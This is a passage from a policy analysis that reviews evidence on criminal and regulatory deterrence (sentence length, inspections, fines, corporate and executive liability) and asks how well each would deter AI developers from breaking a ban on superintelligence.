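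Shavell's point that people give little weight to distant years can explain much of this pattern. To an offender who discounts the future at 20% a year, a ten-year sentence weighs about as much as 4.2 undiscounted years, and a twenty-year sentence as much as 4.9. Doubling the sentence therefore makes the threat only 16% worse, or 39% worse at a discount rate of 10%. At 20%, California's fourfold increase would have felt like an increase of about 60%.

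A chief executive who goes to prison for a year probably also loses the job and the chance to lead the project. A twenty-year sentence would not add to those losses. So a bill that introduces prison where the only penalty was a fine may deter executives considerably, even if later raising the maximum sentence adds very little.

### An experiment in which severity deterred more

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which severity deterred more than certainty, the opposite of the usual result. In each of 30 rounds, 139 students at the University of Queensland received a profit and then either paid a fixed cost to comply with a regulation or broke it and risked an inspection and a fine. Across rounds, Friesen raised the chance of inspection while lowering the fine, or the reverse, so that the expected fine stayed the same.

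In some rounds, compliance cost more than the expected fine, so a risk-neutral student would have broken the rule. Large, unlikely fines worked better there than small, likely ones. In six of Friesen's ten comparisons among these rounds, compliance fell as inspections became more likely and fines smaller. It rose in two, though only one of those rises was statistically clear, and did not change significantly in the other two. In most comparisons where the expected fine exceeded the cost of compliance, the balance between the likelihood of inspection and the size of the fine made no difference.

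The students' attitudes to risk explain the result fairly well, much as Becker's theory predicts. In a separate lottery task, 83% were risk-averse and only 4% liked risk, and the more risk-averse students complied more often. Friesen also cites an earlier price-fixing experiment by Block and Gerety, in which students responded more to the size of the fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection.

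Friesen argues, with some reason, that students may be better subjects for studying regulation, because many of them will become the managers who decide whether to comply. Severity mattered most when the expected fine was smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. This could be important for AI, where existing fines are probably too small in the same way. But the students knew the exact odds, earned about 30 Australian dollars each, and risked neither prison nor disgrace. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) describe the results of other experiments as mixed.

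### Swiftness in Hawaii and elsewhere

Researchers have studied swiftness much less than certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin says the theory is also unclear, because delaying a fine always helps the person who owes it, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

The best-known test of swift and certain punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), a programme started by the judge Steven Alm. People on probation in Hawaii had been missing or failing as many as ten drug tests before their probation officers reported them to the court. HOPE introduced frequent random tests and an immediate but short stay in jail for every violation. Most hearings took place within 72 hours. In a randomised trial, 13% of the people assigned to HOPE failed a drug test, against 46% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also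 spent about half as many days incarcerated, although the programme jailed people more quickly.

The federal government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and researchers tested a similar programme in Delaware. The table shows the arrest rates Roodman reports.

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Arrested under HOPE or similar | Arrested under ordinary probation |
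|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 493 | 12 months | 21% | 47% |
| Four states | About 1,500 | 650 days | 40% | 44% |
| Delaware | 384 | 18 months | 53% | 56% |

Lattimore and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* that arrests in the four-state trial were largely similar under the two kinds of probation. In two states, courts revoked probation more often under HOPE. Roodman reads the results slightly more favorably because the average number of arrests per person fell from 0.83 to 0.70, but he finds no clear reduction in convictions.

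Nobody has a settled explanation for the disappointing results. The sites mostly did what the programme required, sanctioning most violations and holding most hearings within a week, if not within three days. Alm blamed departures from his model and said that HOPE had always relied on treatment and encouragement as well as punishment. Mark Kleiman, who had helped to evaluate the original programme, thought that the trial had imposed too rigid a design on local officials. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* reports that the researchers cautioned against treating the trial as a final verdict on such programmes.

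HOPE made punishment both faster and more certain, so even the Hawaiian result does not isolate the effect of swiftness. The program also depended on unusual conditions. A drug test detects a violation cheaply, and people on probation have already lost some of their rights, so a judge can jail them within days. Executives accused of building a forbidden model would have the full protections of a criminal trial. A licensing system might come closer to HOPE, because a regulator could suspend a developer's permission to train while the case was still in court.

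### Whether the same reasons apply to executives

There are several explanations for why street offenders respond weakly to longer sentences, and they do not all apply to people who run companies.

Of the explanations for weak deterrence, impulse applies least to AI developers. Poor self-control is the leading explanation for why young people in Florida barely responded to adult penalties. A frontier training run takes months of preparation, and many people have to approve money, chips and staff for it. Executives may still make bad decisions, but they have time to consider the risk of prison before starting a run.

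Ignorance of the law should also matter much less. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* attributes the failure of severe penalties partly to how little criminals know about the sanctions for specific crimes. A company's lawyers will know the maximum sentence the day a bill passes, so executives are more likely to respond to a change in severity, as the Italian prisoners did.

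But good lawyers also tell their clients when a threat is weak. Tyler stresses that people act on the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one. After Britain made it a crime in 1967 to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit, deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights. Most of the gain faded within a few years. The criminologist H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman reviews, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned how low it was. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven. An AI company would probably discover much sooner that a regulator had few inspectors, so an AI law might not deter companies for even a few years.

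An executive who borrows billions of dollars for data centres that will take years to pay for themselves must care about the distant future, so a prison term several years away should weigh more with such a person than with a car thief. But executives who expect superintelligence soon may still discount the penalty steeply, because they doubt that courts and prisons will work as they do now by the time a case reaches judgment.

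Stigma may make certainty even more important for executives than for ordinary offenders. *Crime deterrence* (Mapping Ignorance, 2017), drawing on Chalfin and McCrary, notes that people with several convictions have already suffered most of the stigma of being known as criminals, so they have less to lose from another arrest. An executive with a clean record would face all of that stigma for the first time. But this depends on whose opinion the executive cares about. If colleagues and investors thought the ban was foolish, prosecution might do little harm to a founder's standing among them, and some might even admire the founder for it.

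AI executives' attitudes to risk are harder to judge. If they were as cautious as Friesen's students, severe penalties would deter them well even if punishment were unlikely. But people who found companies and stake them on very expensive training runs are probably more tolerant of risk than the average student, and may expect their gambles to pay off because earlier ones did. They may not resemble the prisoners in Block and Gerety's experiment either, because a person can take large risks with investors' money and still be quite timid about prison.

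Optimism weakens the deterrent effect of longer sentences in a more predictable way. If an executive puts the chance of prison at 50%, raising the sentence from ten years to twenty adds five years to the expected penalty. If the executive puts the chance at 5%, the same change adds only six months. Raising that chance from 5% to 15% would add a year, even if the sentence stayed at ten years. Executives may well pay closer attention to sentencing law than burglars do, but this will make little difference if they are sure they will never be convicted.

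## Whether companies respond to enforcement

Paper mills and building firms are more like AI developers than burglars are, and Becker's model should fit these companies better. But researchers know less about them than about street offenders. The best evidence is on inspections and civil fines, with very little on prosecution.

### What the reviews found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues published the first systematic review of the field, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, in 2014. They searched 41 databases and other sources for studies, in English and from before 2012, that measured the effect of a legal intervention on corporate misconduct. Studies qualified if they had a comparison group, compared results with an earlier period, or reported a usable correlation. The reviewers counted civil and administrative violations as well as crimes, and accepted official records, laboratory experiments and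 surveys asking people what they would do. They found 265 qualifying studies, though many lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect.

The team sorted the interventions into types. "Law" meant a statute restricting what companies may do. "Punitive sanctions" included fines, prosecutions, convictions and jail. "Regulatory policy" meant mainly inspections and the regulator's staff and budget. The table gives the average result for each type, from studies of companies that did not follow them over time. A positive number means less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and group differences are in standard deviations.

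| Intervention | Number of studies | Type of result | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | Group difference | 0.02 | Borderline |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Group difference | 0.20 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 8 | Group difference | 0.87 | Yes |
| Several measures combined | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 | Yes |

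The full review has 25 such averages, including some for individuals and for regions. Sixteen of them point towards deterrence, but only four are statistically significant, and none of the four concerns laws or punitive sanctions alone.

The two results for regulatory policy contradict each other. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some companies into defiance, though they acknowledge this is conjecture. It seems at least as likely that regulators focus inspections on companies they distrust, so the most inspected companies may also have the most violations, even if every inspection helps. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department website, rates these strategies "Ineffective". For regulatory policy, it cites the 18 correlational studies but omits the eight that found a large effect, so the rating is harsher than the evidence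 supports.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues analysed 80 effects from 58 studies in *What Works?* (2016), a later version of the review. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every kind of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. They suggest this is because corporate crime covers so many kinds of offender and behaviour that no single tool suits them all. They recommend combining regular inspections with some education for the industry.

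They also see support for "responsive regulation", an approach associated with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to penalties if a company resists. Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) found their conclusions credible but noted that they leave open which mix of punishment and persuasion works.

The result for combined measures may partly reflect how the 2014 review classified studies. It counted a study as testing combined measures if the researchers had merged several measures into one score, for instance by adding managers' estimates of the chance of inspection to their estimates of the chance of prosecution. A score built from several answers is usually more reliable than a single answer, so it can correlate more strongly with offending even if combining enforcement tools has no extra effect. The correlation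 is also small, at 0.11, and accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, a review of laboratory and field experiments, provides somewhat better support. It found that combined measures reduced corruption more than single ones, but the experiments concerned the public sector rather than companies.

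Some of the reviewers later used the same data to argue, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), that averaging results is problematic in a field with such loosely defined concepts. An average that combines oil spills with price-fixing, for example, may not describe either well.

Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, counted results rather than averaging them. Among the 35 studies they reviewed, inspections were associated with better behaviour in six out of nine, and sanctions in six out of twelve. These counts don't reflect the size of each effect or the quality of each study. The search was not systematic, and the Dutch financial regulator paid for 80% of the project. Still, in both this review and the earlier ones, the evidence for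 inspections is better than the evidence for penalties.

### Inspections

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of the sites it inspects at random, which avoids the bias that arises when regulators pick the worst offenders. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and paid 26% less in workers' compensation. The researchers found no reduction in the firms' sales, employment, wages or credit ratings.

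This is probably the most trustworthy result in the field, but deterrence may explain only part of it. An employer who fixes a guard rail because an inspector pointed out the problem is responding to advice rather than a threat. But a systematic review by Canada's Institute for Work & Health suggests that penalties matter. EHS Today's *Penalties Resulting from Health and Safety Inspections Reduce Workplace Injuries* (2016) reports that inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries, and worked much better than the mere possibility of an inspection. That is discouraging for a ban on superintelligence, which has to influence companies before anyone has punished them.

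The California study also measured injuries, whereas much of this research counts violations. Braithwaite argues that policymakers want companies to obey safety laws mainly because they want fewer deaths and injuries. AI laws are likewise meant mainly to reduce harm, so high compliance with a transparency law such as SB 53 would be weak evidence of safety.

### Fines at paper mills

A study of water pollution found a much larger effect on companies that the regulator had not punished. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 state and federal authorities. Each mill had to report every month how much of two common pollutants it discharged, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited. The mills committed 423 violations from 1988 to 1996, but regulators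 issued only 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The fines averaged $48,000, which works out to about $2,700 per violation.

In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because fining one mill showed the others that the regulator was willing to impose fines. This reputation effect alone reduced violations by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The absolute change was modest. A typical authority had nine or ten of these mills and about two violations a year, so a fine prevented one or two violations in the following year.

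Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine did. Since the average mill already had about one inspection a year, the study cannot show how mills would have behaved without inspections. It also confirms that regulators target likely offenders. Before Shimshack and Ward corrected for this, inspections appeared to go with more violations, which may explain some of the puzzling averages in the 2014 review.

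They also estimated that a 1% larger fine was associated with a 0.11% lower rate of violations, which is close to the elasticity of −0.12 for prison sentences under California's three-strikes law. But there were only 24 fines, so this estimate mostly reflects the difference between getting a fine and getting none. It is a poor guide to whether a fine of $1 million would have deterred the mills more than one of $48,000.

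The study has other weaknesses. States did not impose fines at random, and a state that begins to fine mills may be getting stricter in other ways too. The mills also measured their own pollution, so after a fine they might have polluted just as much and reported less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, and found no clear sign that they did. But inspectors had to discuss visits with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its pollution temporarily.

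The employees who wrote the reports had a strong reason to be honest, since they could go to jail for deliberate misreporting. So criminal law may have helped make the civil fines effective by protecting the information the regulator relied on. An AI law could use prison in the same limited way, against people who falsify safety reports or records of computing power. Falsification would be far easier to prove than the crime of building a superintelligent system.

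### Closure, publicity and conscience

Studies of what companies believe about enforcement find less evidence that penalties work. Ishwardat and colleagues review one in which companies that saw a higher risk of having to close a facility complied more, but their estimates of the chance of detection and the likely penalty made no difference to compliance. This fits the earlier conclusion that an order to delete a model could matter more than any fine.

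In two interview studies from the same review, managers said penalties against their own company or others had not made them comply more. They treated news of other companies' penalties as a reminder of the rules and as reassurance that the regulator was punishing competitors who broke them. Many people prefer to say they obey the law out of conscience, so these answers deserve some scepticism. The paper mills' discharges, which changed after a fine, are better evidence than interviews.

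Conscience may still matter. Ishwardat and colleagues cover eight studies of personal convictions, all of which linked these convictions to better behaviour. In one survey, 80% of farmers and homebuilders and 60% of boatyard operators said that a civic duty to comply motivated them. AI executives could feel a similar duty to obey a ban, but those who believe that democracies must reach AGI first might feel a duty to keep developing it.

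Bad publicity also seems to influence companies, although only two studies in that review tested it. In one, a published list of polluters predicted compliance better than sanctions did. The apparent effect of prosecution shrinks in studies that control for other influences, so Simpson and colleagues suggest that some of it may come from damage to a company's reputation rather than from the prosecution itself.

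A bad reputation costs a company money only if customers, lenders or employees care about the offence. They might well abandon a developer that had lied to them about safety. But a customer who only wants the most capable model has less reason to leave a developer for building it illegally.

### What is known about prosecution

Neither study can isolate the effect of criminal law, because the fines on the paper mills were civil and the 2014 review grouped prosecution and jail with fines. The review's results for that whole category are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is −0.02 to 0.18 for the ten correlational studies and −1.10 to 1.50 for the five that compared groups. The second interval is compatible with either a large deterrent effect or a large increase in offending. These studies therefore don't establish whether punishment deters companies.

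*Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), the reviewers' plan for an updated review, says that researchers know relatively little about whether prosecution produces more compliance than civil lawsuits or regulation. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Rorie and Schell-Busey, 2021), a handbook chapter, concludes that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently and that simply making new laws against corporate crime is ineffective. Fines seemed to work only briefly, and only when they were very high. Fines also worked only briefly on the paper mills, but $48,000 does not seem a very high fine for a large industrial plant.

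The 2014 review found that punitive sanctions were associated with fewer financial offences in studies of companies. Among studies of individuals, one set found more financial offences and another found no significant effect. Simpson and colleagues take this as a hint that punishing companies may deter financial crime better than punishing people, which bears on the proposals to imprison executives. This is only a hint, because each comparison rests on a handful of studies, and prosecutors presumably choose the worst offenders, as inspectors do.

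So no body of research shows that prosecution deters companies, and there is no good evidence that it fails to. The case for prison has to rest on the reasoning about money and stigma in the earlier sections, and on whatever can be learned from particular crimes such as price-fixing.

### From paper mills to frontier developers

A regulator could inspect frontier developers often because there are so few of them. Inspectors made about 237 visits a year to the 217 paper mills. With five developers, the same number of visits would be nearly one a week for each. AI inspections would need rarer skills and probably take longer, but a government could afford to keep inspectors at every frontier developer permanently. The small number of developers may be the most encouraging difference between the two industries, since the evidence for inspections is better than the evidence for penalties.

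News of enforcement would also spread easily among frontier developers. One study that Ishwardat and colleagues describe found that a penalty deterred other companies only within the same American state. Another found that companies complied more when they knew the details of particular cases, but not when they were only vaguely aware that cases existed. Everybody who runs a frontier developer would hear about an action against a rival within a day, and their lawyers would read every document in the case.

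But a regulator needs violations to punish before it can build a reputation for enforcement. The authorities in the mill study could look for them at 423 mills. With only five developers, the first forbidden training run might be the only one that mattered, so no earlier case would have shown the others that the government would enforce the law. Strictly enforcing lesser duties, such as New York's filing and reporting rules, would at least show that the state acts when developers break the law.

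It is uncertain whether that reputation would carry over to a grave crime. A company that has been fined for a late report may still doubt that a prosecutor would try to imprison its chief executive, since a different official would make that decision under much greater political pressure. The effect on the mills also fell by more than half in the second year, so a regulator would have to keep finding violations to punish.

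The mills had numerical limits on their discharges, which they measured every month. The research on mills is therefore a better guide to a law that limits the computing power used in training than to one that forbids superintelligence as such. A developer can count arithmetic operations much as a mill can measure pollution, but there is no agreed way to measure superintelligence.

An AI developer could gain far more from breaking the law than a mill could. A mill that exceeded its limit could produce more or spend less on cleaning its wastewater, and occasional fines averaging $48,000 seem to have been enough to offset much of that gain. The developer in the earlier worked example had $20 billion to gain and would have broken the law even if punishment were certain. A regulator's tough reputation raises a company's estimate of the chance of punishment, so the reputation effect that Shimshack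 and Ward found could deter such a developer only if the penalty already exceeded its gain.

The companies in these studies could also obey the law without giving up much. A mill could maintain its equipment, pay more attention to its discharges and go on selling paper, and the inspected firms in California lost no detectable sales. An AI developer can publish a safety framework or run extra tests with similarly little sacrifice, but a ban would require it to abandon what its leaders may regard as the company's whole purpose. One American study of hazardous waste, included in Ishwardat and colleagues' review, found that education and guidance from regulators were associated with fewer minor violations but not with fewer major ones. AI regulators might similarly achieve good compliance on paperwork but have little influence over the most important decisions.

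Size may also make enforcement less effective against AI developers. The California firms had only one plant each, according to Harvard's 2012 summary of the study, and an inspector can see most of what happens at a single-plant firm. A frontier developer may train models in several data centres, some of them owned by other companies. Of the eight studies of size that Ishwardat and colleagues found, five suggest that larger organisations are less likely to comply and two suggest that they are more likely to.

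A ban on superintelligence would also have to prevent a much larger share of violations than the fines on paper mills did. Cutting violations by two-thirds is an excellent result for a river, which can recover from the violations that remain. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance per year of starting a forbidden training run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 93%. If enforcement cut each developer's yearly chance by two-thirds, as fines did for the mills, the chance over five years would still be 57%. To bring that chance down to 10%, enforcement would have to prevent about 96% of the violations.

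## Punishing the company or the people who run it

Preventing nearly every violation requires influencing the people who could start a forbidden training run. A fine on their company affects them only indirectly, through the value of their shares or the risk of losing their jobs. Prison punishes them personally, but prosecutors must first show who was responsible.

### Who ends up paying a company's fine

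In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the law professor John Coffee gives an influential account of why fines on companies deter less than expected. He starts with the problem that the fine needed to deter a company may be more than it owns. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap", and Shavell later analysed it as the judgment-proof problem.

Even when a company can pay a fine, the cost falls on people other than those who committed the crime. Shareholders lose money as their shares fall in value, and creditors' loans become riskier. If the fine threatens the company's survival, managers may lay off workers who gained nothing from the crime. Where competition is weak, the company may recover the money by raising prices, so customers overcharged by a price-fixer could end up paying its fine.

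Coffee thought judges understood this and kept fines low. After makers of electrical equipment conspired to fix prices in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, or about 0.1% of its profit. Coffee imagined a company that faced a $25 million fine and warned that it might have to close plants. Politicians, unions and newspapers would soon ask the court for mercy.

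Managers also have their own interests. Suppose a manager considers a criminal conviction three times as bad as losing the job. If breaking the law carries a 25% chance of conviction, and refusing carries a 75% chance of dismissal, the two threats are equally strong. If the chance of conviction is slightly lower, the manager breaks the law, even if the company would do better by obeying it.

Coffee believed in 1981 that most corporate crime began with middle managers whose superiors demanded results and didn't ask how the managers got them. This applies only partly to AI, because senior executives would have to approve a training run that cost billions of dollars and could hardly blame it on a subordinate. But Coffee also observed that engineers can become so devoted to a project that they suppress bad safety findings. A team at a frontier developer might leave a worrying test result out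 of a report because the launch was a week away, and a fine on the company would do little to stop them.

Some economists associated with the University of Chicago wanted to punish only the company, expecting it to discipline its own staff. Coffee replied that a company has little reason to do so if it expects to profit from the crime even after paying the fine. But he also opposed punishing only individuals, because a large company could then let a middle manager take the punishment and keep making the same demands of the next one. He recommended prosecuting both. The evidence against each is largely the same, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence.

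### When a company cannot control its staff

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked why the state should punish employees if their company already pays for all the harm it does. Such a company wants its staff to be careful, but it can only dismiss or sue them. Dismissal means little to people who can easily find other jobs, and most employees, if sued, could pay for only a fraction of the harm.

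In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm, and taking care lowers an employee's chance of causing one from 4% to 1%. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. The harshest penalty the company can impose is withholding the year's pay after an accident.

The company must offer a wage of $32,323 to leave a careful employee with $30,000 on average. But a careless employee would expect $31,030 from the same job, so the employee doesn't take care. If the state fines employees $100,000 for causing an accident, the company must raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careful employee still expects $30,000, but a careless one now expects only $28,000, so taking care is worthwhile. The fine also helps the company, whose total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

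The same argument applies to prison when even the largest fine an employee could pay is too small to deter them. Polinsky and Shavell would imprison only employees who took less than proper care. Employees could then avoid prison by taking proper care, so the threat might work without the state imprisoning anyone.

The model assumes that the company wants to prevent the harm but cannot control its staff, so it fits an engineer who skips a safety check much better than a chief executive who orders a forbidden training run. A founder who controls a company has no employer trying to prevent the run, and the other owners may want it. Coffee provides a better argument for punishing such a founder: an executive usually receives only part of the company's gain, and the state can threaten prison when no fine would be large enough.

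### How the law assigns guilt

American federal law makes it fairly easy to hold a company criminally liable. According to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, a company is liable if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee need not be senior. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call this liability "wide-ranging".

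English law is narrower than American law. Traditionally, a company was guilty of a serious crime only if its "directing mind", usually the board and top executives, committed it. Parliament has since widened the rule. As Slabe describes the present test, the offender must be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. The difference between the two countries matters little for a large training run, since senior managers would have to approve it. However, if a junior team exceeded a legal limit without telling anyone senior, the company could be guilty in the United States but probably not in England.

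Both countries' rules require a person with a guilty mind, so they don't easily cover a crime that an AI system commits by itself. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat such a system as the company's employee. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were.

Convicting a company does not convict the people who run it. Prosecutors normally have to prove that an executive took part in the crime with the required state of mind. The main American exception, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs, although the jury could not agree whether the company was guilty. The Court said the law allowed convicting someone "otherwise innocent but standing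 in responsible relation to a public danger". Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the drugs.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to John Park, the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated sanitation to subordinates, but in 1970 he had received a warning about another warehouse. The court held that officers with the necessary authority must prevent violations as well as correct them. An officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct a violation, though prosecutors must still prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

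Such a doctrine would make AI executives easier to prosecute, because they could no longer escape liability by making sure that nobody told them what the engineers were doing. But courts may not accept it as a basis for long sentences. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison terms for two officers of a company that had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Bloomberg BNA reported that one judge in the majority wrote that prison for somebody else's offence would raise serious constitutional concerns. He accepted the sentences because the trial court had found the two men negligent.

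A legislature may therefore have to choose between a short sentence that is easier to impose and a long one that requires proof of knowledge or recklessness. The evidence on ordinary crime favours the short sentence.

Federal policy has also turned against strict liability. A May 2025 executive order called criminal enforcement of strict liability offences in federal regulations "generally disfavored" (Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues, *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability*). According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), the order treats prosecution as a last resort. Congress could still write strict liability into an AI law, but the executive branch would decide whether to enforce it.

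The Sarbanes-Oxley Act takes another approach by requiring the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to personally certify its financial reports. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty. Executives can no longer say that the accounts were someone else's responsibility, but prosecutors must still prove that an executive knew the accounts were false.

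Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision, was acquitted in 2005. At least four of the company's former finance chiefs were on the government's list of convictions in corporate fraud cases, according to CFO magazine. That list also included 214 chief executives over the five years to July 2007, but many of the cases relied on older fraud laws, and a count of convictions is weak evidence of how much fraud the act prevented. The effect of certification is also hard to isolate because the same act tightened the rules for auditors and internal controls.

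Lawmakers could copy the certificate for AI even if nobody knows how much fraud it has prevented. Before each large training run, the chief executive would sign a certificate stating the planned computing power and the safety tests completed so far. Engineers would then have good reason to report problems to the chief executive in writing. If the certificate were false, prosecutors could bring a case without proving that the system was superintelligent.

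### An executive's choice

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example was worth $150 billion and stood to gain $20 billion from a forbidden model. Suppose its value would rise by that amount, everyone involved would keep their shares even after a conviction, and each of them had a 10% chance of a ten-year prison sentence. A risk-neutral person would go ahead unless they considered the sentence at least ten times as bad as their own gain was good.

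| Person | Share of the company | Personal gain | Prison deters if it seems worse than losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10% | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Hired chief executive | 1% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Senior engineer | 0.01% | $2 million | $20 million |

Taken literally, this example implies that the founder would have to find ten years in prison worse than losing everything, since a 10% stake is worth only $15 billion. But money matters less to people the more of it they have. Another $2 billion would barely change a founder's life, while ten years in prison would ruin much of it. A founder who cared only about personal comfort should therefore be fairly easy to deter. Ten years is also a realistic sentence. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom received 25 years and Jeffrey Skilling of Enron more than 24 (Los Angeles Times, 2009).

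The hired chief executive might also lose the job by refusing. Suppose refusing carries a 50% chance of dismissal, and a dismissed executive would lose $100 million in shares not yet earned. Going ahead is then worth another $50 million on average, and the figure in the last column rises from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A board that wanted the law to work could promise not to dismiss anyone for refusing to break it.

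Doubling the chance of prison to 20% would halve every figure in that column. Doubling the sentence to twenty years would do much less, because people give little weight to distant years. The value of the model matters even more. If it added $1 trillion to the company's value, the founder would gain $100 billion. For someone who valued the hundredth billion as much as the first, a 10% risk of ten years in prison would not outweigh that gain under any plausible valuation of those years. Few people value money that way, but a founder who wants it to build something rather than to spend it might.

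### Founders with other motives

Some AI executives say they are building the technology for reasons that have little to do with money. Sam Altman told Elon Musk in a 2015 email, which later became public through litigation, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

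Neither statement is about breaking the law, so it is only an inference that someone who believed them might accept prison. The inference is plausible, because people have willingly gone to prison for causes much smaller than preventing human extinction or curing major diseases. Suppose a founder thinks a rival's system could kill everyone, and that finishing first would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. Amodei's hope could have a similar effect, because a founder who expected to cure major diseases could measure each year of delay in deaths.

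Perhaps few founders would go that far. They risk nothing by talking about saving the world while the work is legal, and such talk helps them recruit staff and raise money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, which suggests that at least some of its founders cared who the rival was. Such a founder might stop if the law reliably stopped the others too.

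A founder with a mission could also lose control of the project, which the table doesn't include. The work would continue while the founder was in prison, perhaps under someone they trusted less. For a founder who fears that AGI will fall into the wrong hands, that could be worse than the years in prison. But this threat only works if the authorities act before the system is finished, so an early arrest or a court order removing such a founder from the company would probably deter them more than a longer sentence after a trial years later.

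### Engineers, directors and investors

A founder cannot train a frontier model alone. Suppose a project depends on twenty people whom the company could not quickly replace, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to take part or of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty take part and keep quiet is about 12%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and they may share the founder's beliefs. Coffee cites experiments in which businessmen accepted more risk in small groups than alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic.

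Engineers have less to gain than founders and can find well-paid legal work elsewhere. The developer could try to pay them higher wages for the risk, as the company in Polinsky and Shavell does. An engineer who found prison as bad as losing $50 million would want $5 million to accept a 10% chance of it. Paying that to 500 engineers would cost $2.5 billion, an eighth of the developer's $20 billion gain. But the offer would be evidence of a crime, and any of the 500 could take it to a prosecutor.

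Threatening engineers could also lead prosecutors to convict the wrong people. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* recounts. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The driver may have deserved the charge, but the case shows how easily blame can fall on the person nearest the accident. An AI company might similarly blame the engineer who launched the system or the safety researcher who signed the last report.

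Cautious people may leave the industry first. Polinsky and Shavell warn that the risk of a mistaken conviction can make employees take excessive care or avoid useful work, especially if they dislike risk. A safety researcher who could go to prison for misjudging a model might choose to study something else. The people who stayed would then be those who worry less about the law, and perhaps about the danger too. An AI law could reduce this problem by protecting employees who object in writing or report a violation, and by limiting personal liability to people with the authority to stop the run, as in *Park*.

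Directors have that authority. Outside directors usually own only a small part of the company, and if convicted they would lose their reputations and their seats on other boards. If they have to approve the budget for a large training run, a prosecutor could threaten a dozen people with charges instead of hundreds. This looks like a promising way to use personal liability, but outside directors depend on managers for information, and a founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors who object.

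Investors can normally lose only what they put in, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that most of them knew about a particular training run. Coffee's "equity fine" was meant to make shareholders bear the cost of a penalty without ruining workers or customers. The court would order the company to issue new shares and give them to a fund for victims of crime. Since the company would not need cash to pay it, the penalty could be much larger than an ordinary fine.

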